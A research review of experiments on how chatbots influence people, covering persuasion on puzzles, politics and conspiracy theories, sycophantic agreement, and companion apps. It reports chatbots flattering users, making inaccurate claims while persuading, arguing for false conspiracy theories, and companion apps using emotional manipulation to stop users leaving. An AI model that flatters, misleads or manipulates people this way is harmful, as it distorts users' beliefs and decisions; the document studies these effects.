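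Jones and colleagues also examined what the successful advisers did. They used a language model to label 14 features of each conversation, such as mathematical arguments, appeals to authority and flattery. Flattery had the strongest link with success. Conversations that contained it had about 1.5 times the odds of ending in agreement, and misleading statements had a similar link. The flattery might have been a result of agreement, since people naturally praise someone who has just agreed with them. To reduce this problem, the researchers looked only at the adviser's opening message and accounted for what the participant had written before it. Flattery in that message was associated with about 2.5 times the odds of success.

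That is suggestive, but flattery was not randomly assigned, and the adviser may have flattered people who already sounded easy to persuade. GPT-5, the model in the fourth experiment, flattered people in 8% of comparable conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was still highly persuasive, so flattery can't be the main source of an AI adviser's influence.

Need for cognition was the trait with the clearest result. Across the first three experiments, an adviser's success rate was 3.9 percentage points higher for each standard deviation lower a person scored on this trait. Someone one standard deviation below average would therefore change their answer about 8 percentage points more often than someone one standard deviation above. Feedback made a much bigger difference than this trait did. In the third experiment, it reduced the success rate of the adviser that was never right by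 27 points, from 48% to 21%.

Need for cognition was one of ten scales in the persuadability questionnaire. After a correction for testing all ten, its link with people's final answers fell just short of significance (p = 0.054), while its link with the change in their confidence remained significant. The scale measures motivation to think rather than reasoning ability, and some experiments on opinions have found the opposite effect, with people high in need for cognition changing their views more. The analysis also doesn't show that people low in need for cognition were worse at telling true claims from false ones. It accounted for whether the adviser was right and found that they changed their answers more often, which would happen if they accepted more advice of both kinds, right and wrong.

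Self-rated expertise gave no detectable protection. On probability problems, self-rated experts were slightly easier to persuade, though this could be chance, given that several comparisons were made. Jones and colleagues conclude that a willingness to think carefully may be more useful than expertise, but this may not hold for real experts, such as a cardiac nurse judging advice about heart medicine.

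### Answers to questions people can't work out

Neither set of experiments let people answer "I don't know". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, July 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people could give this answer. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in writing, and the language model they used got them wrong almost every time.

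In the first experiment, people without the chatbot declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a replication with stored AI answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as it does at the top of many search results. When people weren't paid for accuracy, they declined 35% of the questions without advice and 1% with it.

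The additional answers were mostly wrong. Among people with nothing at stake, those without AI advice got 27.5% of all the questions right, and those with it got 9.2% right. The chatbot must therefore have replaced some answers that people would have got right, as well as filling in blanks. In the one experiment that asked about confidence, the average rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

Marcoccia and colleagues also tried paying people 10 cents for each correct answer and deducting 10 cents for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for declining to answer. With these payments, people who had access to the chatbot consulted it a little less and got more questions right, but they still rarely declined. At these rates, a person with average results in the second experiment would have lost about 38 cents over six questions with the chatbot and about 8 cents without it.

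Marcoccia and colleagues argue that such behaviour can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was nearly always wrong. But the participants didn't know that. When the researchers tested several leading models, the models often got most of the six questions right, so it isn't foolish to expect a chatbot to know the colour of a uniform. The experiments are convincing evidence that an available answer discourages people from admitting ignorance, but weaker evidence that people were being careless.

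The study did not measure reasoning ability, so the result concerns people in general. The film questions would still suit a study of weaker reasoners, because nobody can deduce the colour of a uniform and clever participants therefore have no advantage in finding the answer alone. If people with high fluid intelligence declined more often or followed the chatbot less even on these questions, that would show better judgement about when to trust it, which the CRT experiments could not isolate.

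False health advice is closer to the harm that people worry about. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 adults try an AI health assistant that gave them misinformation in either a more or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Participants trusted the more conversational version more. Liao and Sundar attribute this to its style, which they say weakened the common belief that machines are mechanical and incapable of subjective judgement.

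They also varied whether people could check the information. A small warning icon did not reduce trust. People became more sceptical only if they clicked a button to verify the assistant's claims, and when clicking was optional, only about half did. Those who chose to click may already have had doubts, although other participants had to click before continuing. The main outcomes were ratings of trust and credibility, which don't show whether people would believe that ginger cures cancer or refuse treatment. The main comparison was between versions of the assistant, so it shows how a conversational style affects people in general, not whether it affects weaker reasoners more.

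Yazan (2026) found that people given both a chatbot and ordinary web search still relied on the chatbot when it was wrong. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on their existing views, such as how far they trusted chatbots, rather than on features of the answer. Some people checked whatever the chatbot told them, while others trusted it by default. If people decide this way, strong reasoners who trust chatbots may never examine a false answer closely enough for their reasoning to help. People who consulted further AI sources tended to be more accurate, but those who used traditional web search did not.

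## Experiments with chatbots told to change opinions

Researchers have run several very large experiments in which they told chatbots to argue for one side of questions such as whether Britain should adopt a particular policy. Unlike a puzzle, such a question has no answer that a strong reasoner can simply work out. Researchers know the average effect on opinions fairly precisely, but they know much less about whose opinions change most, and hardly any of their evidence concerns reasoning ability.

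### How far people move on average

Until recently, chatbots seemed about as persuasive as people. When Hölbling and colleagues combined seven studies with 17,422 participants, the difference between AI and human persuaders was 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. But their search ended in May 2025, and seven of the twelve comparisons they found used a single written message instead of a conversation. Five of the twelve used models from the GPT-3 generation.

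*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in Britain, covering 707 political issues. Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points on a 100-point scale, while talking to GPT-4o moved them by about 9. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could have stopped after two exchanges and still been paid.

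The same team tried two ways of training chatbots to be more persuasive. The first, training open models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations, made no detectable difference. The second used another model, trained on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the other person's view. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction, much as the Chai app did for engagement. This added 2.3 points to the open models' baseline of 7.3, and made a small open model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Leading commercial models gained well under a point.

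Developers can also make a chatbot more persuasive through general training. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version, although the two were about the same size and differed only in their later training. The researchers would expect a slightly smaller gain from training a model with a hundred times as much computing power. When they combined the most persuasive model, prompt and training method, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points overall and 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed with the chatbot's position.

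Opinions of well-known politicians seem harder to change. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for one of the two leading candidates in elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Americans who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot ended up 2.9 points closer to Donald Trump, on a 100-point scale between the candidates, than those who talked to a pro-Harris one. The gaps were 10.0 points in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. These figures compare people whom chatbots tried to persuade in opposite directions, whereas the British figures compare persuasion with no persuasion. If both chatbots in a country were equally effective, each moved people by only about half the gap.

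Lin and colleagues also tested chatbot persuasion on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. Among 193 people without an extreme view, those who heard the case for the measure ended up 22.7 points more favourable than those who heard the case against. Most American voters had probably heard much more about Trump and Harris than about psychedelics. The sample was small, but the difference from the presidential result is large enough to suggest that the effect depends heavily on the subject.

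Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with groups of increasingly skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether their partner was human. Some persuaders were members of the public selected through a four-round tournament that began with 1,154 contestants. Others were debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The table shows how far each group moved opinions, compared with a neutral chat.

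| Persuader | Number of persuaders | Effect on opinion (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Selected members of the public | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI | 6 models | about 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI, study their old conversations and see what the AI would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which could be due to chance. The researchers also estimated each human persuader's effect separately, and none did better than the AI average.

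In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21 pence on average and professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence. Neither effect was detectable when the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later.

The format favored the AI because everyone typed, the human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text, and nobody knew their partner. A doctor or an old friend might be more persuasive than a champion debater who is a stranger. For the question of who is vulnerable, the size of the AI's own effect matters more than how it compares with human persuaders, but all the figures so far are averages over people in general.

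### Persuasion by volume

Chatbots persuade largely by supplying many factual claims. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, prompting the model to focus on facts and evidence shifted people's opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when it was simply prompted to be persuasive. Prompts to tell stories or appeal to moral values were less persuasive than the one about facts. Across prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

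That correlation could have other causes, but Lin and colleagues also tested the role of facts by randomly assigning some participants in Canada and Poland to chatbots told not to use facts or evidence. With those chatbots, the gap between people who heard opposite sides fell from 10.0 points to about 4.2 in Canada, and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland.

Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's message length and speed to roughly match the debaters'. Without the limits, the AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. With the limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Because the limits changed both length and speed, the experiment can't separate their effects. Long, fast messages may also leave people less opportunity to think of objections.

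The researchers suggest three reasons why making more claims might be more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person, or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. A long list can impress people even if they don't follow the claims, which they would have to do for the content to persuade them.

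How long the effects last is weak evidence against the idea that the number alone is enough. Psychologists generally expect opinions that people adopt without much thought to fade faster, but after five to ten months, 14% of the AI's original effect remained, compared with 5% of the human persuaders'. Both effects had shrunk so much that the comparison is imprecise, but there is no sign that the AI's effect was unusually shallow.

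When the chatbots made more claims, they also made more false ones. Across the experiments on 707 issues, 81% of the chatbots' claims were rated accurate in fact-checking. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. In the most persuasive combination, the AI made 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate.

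The false claims don't seem to have made these chatbots more persuasive. When the team told one large open model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model trying to produce 20 relevant facts in a few minutes may run out of accurate ones. It is slightly reassuring that the falsehoods may not have been a persuasion tactic, but people who believe them are still misinformed.

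People were very bad at noticing false claims. In the contest between AI and human persuaders, the share of a partner's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with how strongly participants felt that the partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

That result is also evidence about strong reasoners, who were presumably among the participants. If the stronger half had been moderately good at noticing falsehoods, with a correlation of 0.2, and the weaker half couldn't do it at all, the overall correlation would have been about 0.1. So probably few participants were good at it. The question was a crude measure, because a person can doubt a statistic without accusing anyone of lying. Still, the result fits the idea that reasoning ability protects people less when checking a claim requires outside information.

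### Arguing for conspiracy theories

Political positions are usually matters of opinion, so a shift of 10 points is hard to call a mistake. Conspiracy theories are a better test of harm because most of them are false. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, a fact-checking model classified 91% of participants' theories as false. The table shows the average change in belief, on a 100-point scale, after a few minutes with a chatbot that argued for or against the theory.

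| Chatbot | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only true claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The standard GPT-4o agreed to argue for the theories about as often as the modified version did, so OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference. GPT-5.2, another OpenAI model, usually argued against the theory it was told to promote, and belief among the people it talked to fell by 14 points.

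The averages in the first experiment hide a difference in how many people changed their beliefs by a large amount. About 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points towards disbelief, while only 7% of those who heard the case for it moved that far towards belief. For a minority, the true case seems to have been more decisive. Costello and colleagues found the same pattern in the later experiment with newer models.

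When told to use only true claims, GPT-4o didn't argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations. In those conversations, it often drifted into arguing against the theory as it brought up accurate information, and belief fell by 14.4 points. In the rest, the chatbot argued for the theory but had only 64% of the standard model's effect.

Some of the effect remained because a chatbot can mislead people with facts. It can mention that a government once ran a secret experiment on its citizens and leave out everything that makes the theory being discussed unlikely. Chandra and colleagues' simulated chatbot did much the same when it could select facts but not invent them. Being good at spotting false statements doesn't protect people from this, because they have to notice what is missing. That takes either background knowledge or the habit of asking what the other side would say.

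After a chatbot argued for a theory, participants read a notice that the AI might have used false information, and then talked to another chatbot that rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this reduced belief by 19.2 points and left people 5.8 points more sceptical than at the start. With standard GPT-4o, they ended up 3.2 points more sceptical. But the false belief was only minutes old, and the notice came from the researchers who had caused it. Someone who has held a belief for six months, and perhaps repeated it to friends, may be harder to correct.

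People were also more cautious in public. In the experiment with newer models, participants wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to post it. Hearing the case against a theory reduced the share who would post in favour of it by 24 percentage points. Hearing the case for it from Claude or Grok raised that share by less than 9 points, which could be due to chance, even though both models raised private belief by more than 20 points. The people most at risk from a false belief may not make it public, so friends may have no chance to argue them out of it.

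### Who moves most

These averages don't show whether a chatbot changes weaker reasoners' opinions more than other people's. The experiments on 707 issues offer an indirect clue. Tailoring arguments to the individual increased persuasion by only 0.4 points, and the researchers take this as support for theories in which different people respond in much the same way to the same messages.

Tailoring can fail even when people differ greatly in susceptibility. If one person moves 20 points whatever the argument and another moves 2, giving them different arguments gains nothing. The personal information was also the wrong kind for this question. It included age, gender, ideology, party, and people's opinions and their reasons for them. A chatbot that knew someone struggled with dense explanations, and used simpler ones, might gain much more than 0.4 points, as McGuire's account would predict.

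The AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew relatively little about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4 points). This doesn't show that AI moves less knowledgeable people further, because the lead also depends on how far the human persuaders moved each group. If the AI moved both groups by 14 points, while humans moved the less knowledgeable by 7.0 and the more knowledgeable by 8.6, the AI's lead would be the same as reported. Twelve other characteristics made no reliable difference to the AI's lead, but this doesn't show whether they affect susceptibility to AI.

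Lin and colleagues used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that repeatedly divides participants by their characteristics, to find groups in which the chatbot changed opinions more or less. In Canada, the most important characteristic was trust in AI, and people who trusted it more changed their opinions more. In Poland it was age, and older people changed their opinions less. The other characteristics included education, income and political interest, but not performance on a reasoning test. Lin and colleagues ran these analyses after seeing the results, and the most important characteristic differed between the two countries, so both findings are tentative.

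Costello and colleagues applied the same method to all four of their experiments together. For each person, they estimated how much the person's final belief would differ between a chatbot arguing for the theory and one arguing against it. The average difference was 17.5 points in the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 in the most movable quarter, so some people do seem much easier to move than others.

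Attitudes to AI best predicted how far people's opinions moved. Opinions moved 5.4 points further for each standard deviation of trust in AI, but 4.2 points less among people who used AI frequently, who may have seen more of its mistakes. Both studies measured trust before the conversation, which avoids the problem with Shaw and Nave's result. Trust is now the characteristic most consistently linked to being moved by a chatbot, across puzzles, elections and conspiracy theories.

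More educated participants changed their opinions slightly less, by 1.6 points. That result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.042), and the researchers report on about ten characteristics, so it could easily be chance. Age, race, religiosity, political identification and conservatism were not reliably linked to how much people changed their opinions.

Education is the closest proxy for reasoning ability in these experiments, but it is a rough one. Suppose the correlation between the two is 0.5, and that education mattered only because better reasoners tend to have more of it. An advantage of 1.6 points for education would then imply one of about 3.2 points for reasoning ability, which is still smaller than the link with trust in AI. This estimate depends entirely on those assumptions, but it suggests that the education result is compatible with a modest role for reasoning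 and gives little support for a dominant one.

The total distance is also a poor measure of vulnerability, because it counts movement towards the truth as well as towards falsehood. The estimate for education therefore can't show whether educated people resisted falsehood better or were just more stubborn. Costello and colleagues do separate the directions when comparing women with men. Women moved somewhat further, but the difference appeared mainly when the chatbot argued against the theory, which is if anything the more useful direction to move in.

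The most vulnerable people may also have been missing from the sample. To take part in Costello and colleagues' experiments, respondents had to pass several attention checks, describe a conspiracy theory in their own words and explain why they partly believed and partly doubted it. A language model judged the description, and people who failed could try once more. The checks were meant to keep out bots and careless respondents, which online panels attract in large numbers, but they would also have excluded anyone who found it hard to explain their mixed views in writing.

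Nobody has answered the question, although the British experiments had enough participants to detect a four-point difference between weaker and stronger reasoners. That takes about 4,900 people under the assumptions used earlier, and the experiments had more than 15 times as many. Adding a two-minute reasoning test to the start of the next such experiment would cost little compared with recruiting tens of thousands of people.

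### Need for cognition in Italy

One experiment on opinions measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Carrillo and colleagues found that people high in it reported changing their views more after talking to a chatbot. This seems to contradict the results from tasks with right answers. Jones and colleagues had found people low in need for cognition easier to persuade, and in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people high in it did better when the chatbot's advice was wrong.

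The Italian participants discussed climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation. They began each conversation by writing at least 50 words about their position, then exchanged ten messages with GPT-4o, Claude, DeepSeek or a small Mistral model. More trusting, agreeable and extraverted people also reported more change. Even a solid result here would concern enjoyment of thinking rather than skill at it.

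The most likely explanation for the contradiction is that the Italian study measured change differently, using people's own estimates of how far their views had moved. Someone who enjoys thinking may count a new consideration as a change of view even if their conclusion stays the same. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people had to choose an answer, so changing their minds meant switching answers.

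The way people use rating scales could also produce the result. Participants rated their own trust in AI, agreeableness, extraversion and need for cognition, and then rated how much they had changed. Some people give high ratings to almost everything. They would report more of each trait and more change, even if the chatbot had the same effect on everyone. Susceptible people are described as high on all four traits, which is a little suspicious because this habit would produce the same pattern. Measuring opinions before and after the conversation would largely remove the problem, because a habit of giving high ratings would affect both measurements.

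Drop-out could also have affected the result, though it's harder to say in which direction. The researchers invited 2,545 people, 814 completed all four conversations, and 770 remained after checks on data quality. People who dislike thinking hard were probably more likely to give up on four long conversations about maths anxiety, or never start them. If the people low in need for cognition who stayed were unusually interested in the chatbot, they would make this group look easier to influence than it is. If they stayed for the money and made little effort, they might report no change, which would make the group look harder to influence and so help to explain the finding.

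Carrillo and colleagues also designed their chatbots to encourage people to reflect on flaws in their own reasoning, which differs from arguing for one side. In the first three exchanges, participants could choose ready-made replies that asked the chatbot for details, told it that it was wrong or asked whether it was sure. People who enjoy thinking may have got more out of this than people who clicked through it. If so, their reported change might be a sign that the conversation went well, and calling them susceptible would be misleading.

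Finally, the result may be real, and people who enjoy thinking may move more when a chatbot gives them good arguments, as the elaboration likelihood model predicts. Effort on a puzzle helps a person find the right answer and so reject a wrong one, but effort on climate policy mostly helps them understand the argument in front of them, which could make it more convincing. The large British experiments show that most of a chatbot's political claims are accurate and that the number of claims matters a great deal to how persuasive it is, so attentive readers would often have plenty of good material to convince them.

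This explanation doesn't fit all the findings, however. Carrillo and colleagues' automatic classifier found logical fallacies in 14.5% of the chatbots' messages, only slightly below the rate in participants' own messages. We might expect careful readers to notice some of these fallacies and change their views less. But the classifier's counts are rough, because it was trained on textbook-style examples and used on machine translations from Italian. It also didn't measure the quality of the other arguments.

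Neither of the conflicting findings is very secure. Jones and colleagues' link was borderline after correction, and Carrillo and colleagues found theirs by searching through dozens of predictors. Together, the measured characteristics of the participants and conversations accounted for about 17% of the variation in reported change, while stable differences between people that the researchers hadn't measured accounted for about 38%. Those differences could include reasoning ability, which the study didn't test.

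## Experiments with chatbots that flatter users or keep them talking

The chatbots in the political and conspiracy experiments argued for a particular position. A sycophantic chatbot takes the user's side, so experiments on flattery measure whether people become more confident in the view they started with.

### Being told you were right

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first checked how often ordinary chatbots take the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask who was in the wrong. Readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but 11 leading models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average.

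They then ran three experiments on people. In the first two, participants imagined being someone the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, participants recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise make amends. The table shows the average effect of approval compared with disapproval.

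| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's warmth | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, varying the stated source | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real quarrel, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. Neither a cold, machine-like tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI weakened the effect on either rating. People did trust a reply less when they were told it came from an AI than when they thought a person had written it.

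The imagined disputes are better evidence than the real ones that flattery misleads people, because outside readers had already agreed on who was at fault. Nobody knows who was right in the real disputes, and some participants who felt they were right may have been.

None of the experiments had a neutral chatbot for comparison. A one-point gap in people's ratings could therefore mean that flattery raised them by half a point and criticism lowered them by half a point, or that criticism caused the whole gap. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval.

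In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) built a neutral chatbot by using a second model to remove validating language from its replies. In one experiment with 1,099 people, the flattering chatbot didn't make users blame the other person in a conflict more than the neutral one did, or consider that person's perspective less. In a three-week experiment, users of the flattering chatbot felt more certain of their views than people whose chatbot challenged them, but no more certain than people with the neutral chatbot.

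These results suggest that much of the gap in the Cheng experiments came from the disapproving replies. They don't prove it, because the two teams asked different questions and, if people read the neutral chatbot as mildly approving, comparing against it would understate flattery's effect. A comparison with people who talked to no chatbot avoids both problems.

### One-sided facts

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions, with 3,285 participants in total. In the first, on gun control, participants talked to an ordinary GPT-4o, one told to validate their views, one told to question them, or one that chatted about cats and dogs.

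*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that, compared with the chat about pets, the validating chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. The challenging chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. The ordinary GPT-4o didn't significantly increase extremity, which the researchers hadn't expected. The validating chatbot's effect was smaller than in most of the political persuasion experiments, though the limits of the scale may partly explain this. The validating chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

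The third experiment separated agreeing with users from giving them facts, which sycophantic chatbots usually do together. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes how 1,183 people talked to a chatbot that either agreed or disagreed with them, and either gave facts about the topic or gave none. Among people who were given facts, those who heard agreement ended up with more extreme attitudes than those who heard disagreement. Iyer reports no such difference among people who were given no facts. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

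Flattery seems to make people like the chatbot, while the selection of facts changes what they believe. Cheng and colleagues found a similar selectivity in chatbot replies. Approving replies were much less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or how that person might see it. Reasoning ability might therefore help people resist one-sided facts even if it does nothing against flattery. But participants in general were bad at noticing the slant, since they tended to see chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and those that disagreed as highly biased.

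### When an agreeable chatbot still helps

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann, reports the experiment that gives the best evidence against the usual worry. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger, how to invest some money, or how much tax someone owes. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided without a chatbot, after talking to an ordinary one for about three minutes, or after talking to one told to help them feel confident in their leaning.

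The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. That is roughly a fifth of the gap between the two groups without a chatbot, which was about one standard deviation. If users had taken the chatbot's arguments at face value, the groups should have ended up further apart. People also became somewhat more accurate in tasks with a right answer.

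With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap between opposite-leaning users was about as wide as it would have been with no chatbot. Sycophancy therefore did push people apart, but with the ordinary chatbot a stronger effect brought them closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann think this effect came from information, because opposite-leaning users converged more after conversations in which the chatbot gave more facts and opposing arguments. Flattery predicted the outcome less well than the balance of arguments did, which fits what Rathje and colleagues found.

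Few of the 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields expected this result; 82.3% had predicted that the ordinary chatbot would widen the gap.

It also seems to conflict with the experiment by Batista and Griffiths, in which people using an ordinary chatbot rarely discovered a hidden number rule. The results probably differ because the chatbot's examples were almost the only evidence in that game, and examples chosen to fit a user's guess can't correct it. In the economic decisions, even a slanted reply usually contained something the user hadn't considered.

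Narrower gaps aren't always an improvement. When the question is how generous to be, two people's answers may converge because both move towards the size of gift the chatbot presents as sensible. The decisions carried little emotion and put nobody's marriage or reputation at stake. The sample was also poorly suited to finding harm among weaker reasoners. About 59% of participants had a degree, compared with 34% of American adults, and the experiment excluded the 13.6% of recruits who got four or more attention or comprehension questions wrong.

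### Goodbyes and weeks of conversation

A chatbot can also affect people by keeping them talking, whether or not it changes any particular belief. De Freitas and colleagues (*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, 2025) studied how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. They had GPT play a user who exchanged four rounds of messages with an app and then said goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each of six apps, and two people sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. Some replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot emotionally. Others pressed the user with questions or carried on as if the user hadn't said goodbye.

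These tactics fit the definition of manipulation better than most of what political chatbots do. A chatbot's claim that it will suffer if the user goes to bed doesn't help the user judge whether to go to bed. But the audit used a model to play the users, so it shows what the apps send but not which people would give in.

De Freitas and colleagues also ran experiments on whether people stay longer after such replies. This outcome is ambiguous, because a person who writes back "I already told you I have to go" has stayed without being persuaded. That annoyed reply is as valuable as an affectionate one to a company that counts messages. It's also hard to say how reasoning ability would help, since seeing through the appeal takes little thought and a person who does so can still feel rude about leaving.

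Single conversations can't show how weeks of chatbot use affect people. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial by MIT and OpenAI. Participants used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and had personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The researchers measured loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang et al., 2025) sets out the trial's pre-registered questions, which were about voices and topics, not how well users reason.

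*How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) reports that the assigned conditions made no significant difference, but people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and more likely to use it in problematic ways. This doesn't show that heavy use caused these problems, since lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Across all conditions, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and also socialised slightly less. However, there was no comparison group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

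A three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. The researchers chose topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

By the end of the study, people with the flattering chatbot were almost as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. Their preference for people was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than that of people with the neutral chatbot. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70), though they spent no less time with other people. After conversations, they reported stronger intentions to act on the chatbot's advice. These effects are modest for three weeks of deliberate flattery, and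 the researchers found no effect on intellectual humility. It is unknown whether the effects would grow over months.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared chatbots adjusted to seek a relationship with the user against chatbots adjusted to avoid one. The relationship-seeking chatbots improved people's mood by about 2.5 percentage points, but this benefit faded with repeated use, and the chatbots didn't improve people's psychological or social health.

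Other evidence on companion chatbots is mixed. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews a six-week study in which college students given a wellness companion fared better than students without it. It also covers a study in which texting a randomly chosen human peer every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. The longest follow-up, *Living with AI Companions* (2026), surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, and linked sustained use to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. The study wasn't randomised, and only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey.

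### Which users change most

Cheng, Ibrahim and Conlon and their co-authors all looked for users who were more affected by sycophancy, but none reports a test of reasoning ability or need for cognition. Rathje and colleagues' main results are averages over all participants. These experiments therefore measure sycophancy's effects on people in general and whether those effects vary with a few other traits.

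Attitudes to AI are the most interesting of those traits, because trust in AI predicted susceptibility in the puzzle, election and conspiracy experiments. The results for flattery are less consistent. In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues found that approval did more to convince people they were in the right if they had positive attitudes to AI. Ibrahim and colleagues found that prior trust in AI advice made no detectable difference to any of their main outcomes over three weeks, and neither did agreeableness or the strength of people's social ties. In the economic decisions, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their original leaning than people who used it less. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that regular users have learned to expect some slant and allow for it, which would mean that experience protects them.

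Approval also had more effect on people who thought their adviser was objective. This result is harder to interpret, because participants judged the adviser's objectivity after reading its reply. Someone who found the reply convincing might well call the adviser objective for that reason.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible. Their averages show that the effect isn't confined to an unusual minority, but not that everyone is equally susceptible. If they had split the participants who discussed real quarrels into weaker and stronger reasoners, the experiment could have reliably detected a difference in the effect between the halves only if it was at least 0.64 points on the seven-point scale, judging by the margin of error on the average effect. Approval would have had to raise the weaker half's ratings by about 1.35 points, nearly twice the stronger half's increase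 of about 0.71. For willingness to make amends, the difference would have had to be larger than the average effect itself.

### Whether approval produces more agreement

Sycophancy could reinforce itself. If people rate agreeable replies highly, and developers train chatbots on those ratings, the next version will agree more and earn still higher ratings. Each step needs separate evidence, and the evidence that people rate agreeable replies highly depends heavily on what the agreeable chatbot is compared with.

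Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of one model: an ordinary version with no special instructions, two that were sycophantic to different degrees, and an "objective" one that put accuracy ahead of agreement. They had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one version, and 198 others each use one for feedback on emails they had written. The table lists their results alongside those of the other experiments.

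| Experiment | Agreeable chatbot compared with | What users preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | A disapproving one | The agreeable one: quality ratings 9–15% higher, willingness to return 13% higher |
| Rathje and colleagues | A disagreeable one | The agreeable one |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | A neutral and a challenging one | The agreeable one: 54.6% of 500 people chose it from the three |
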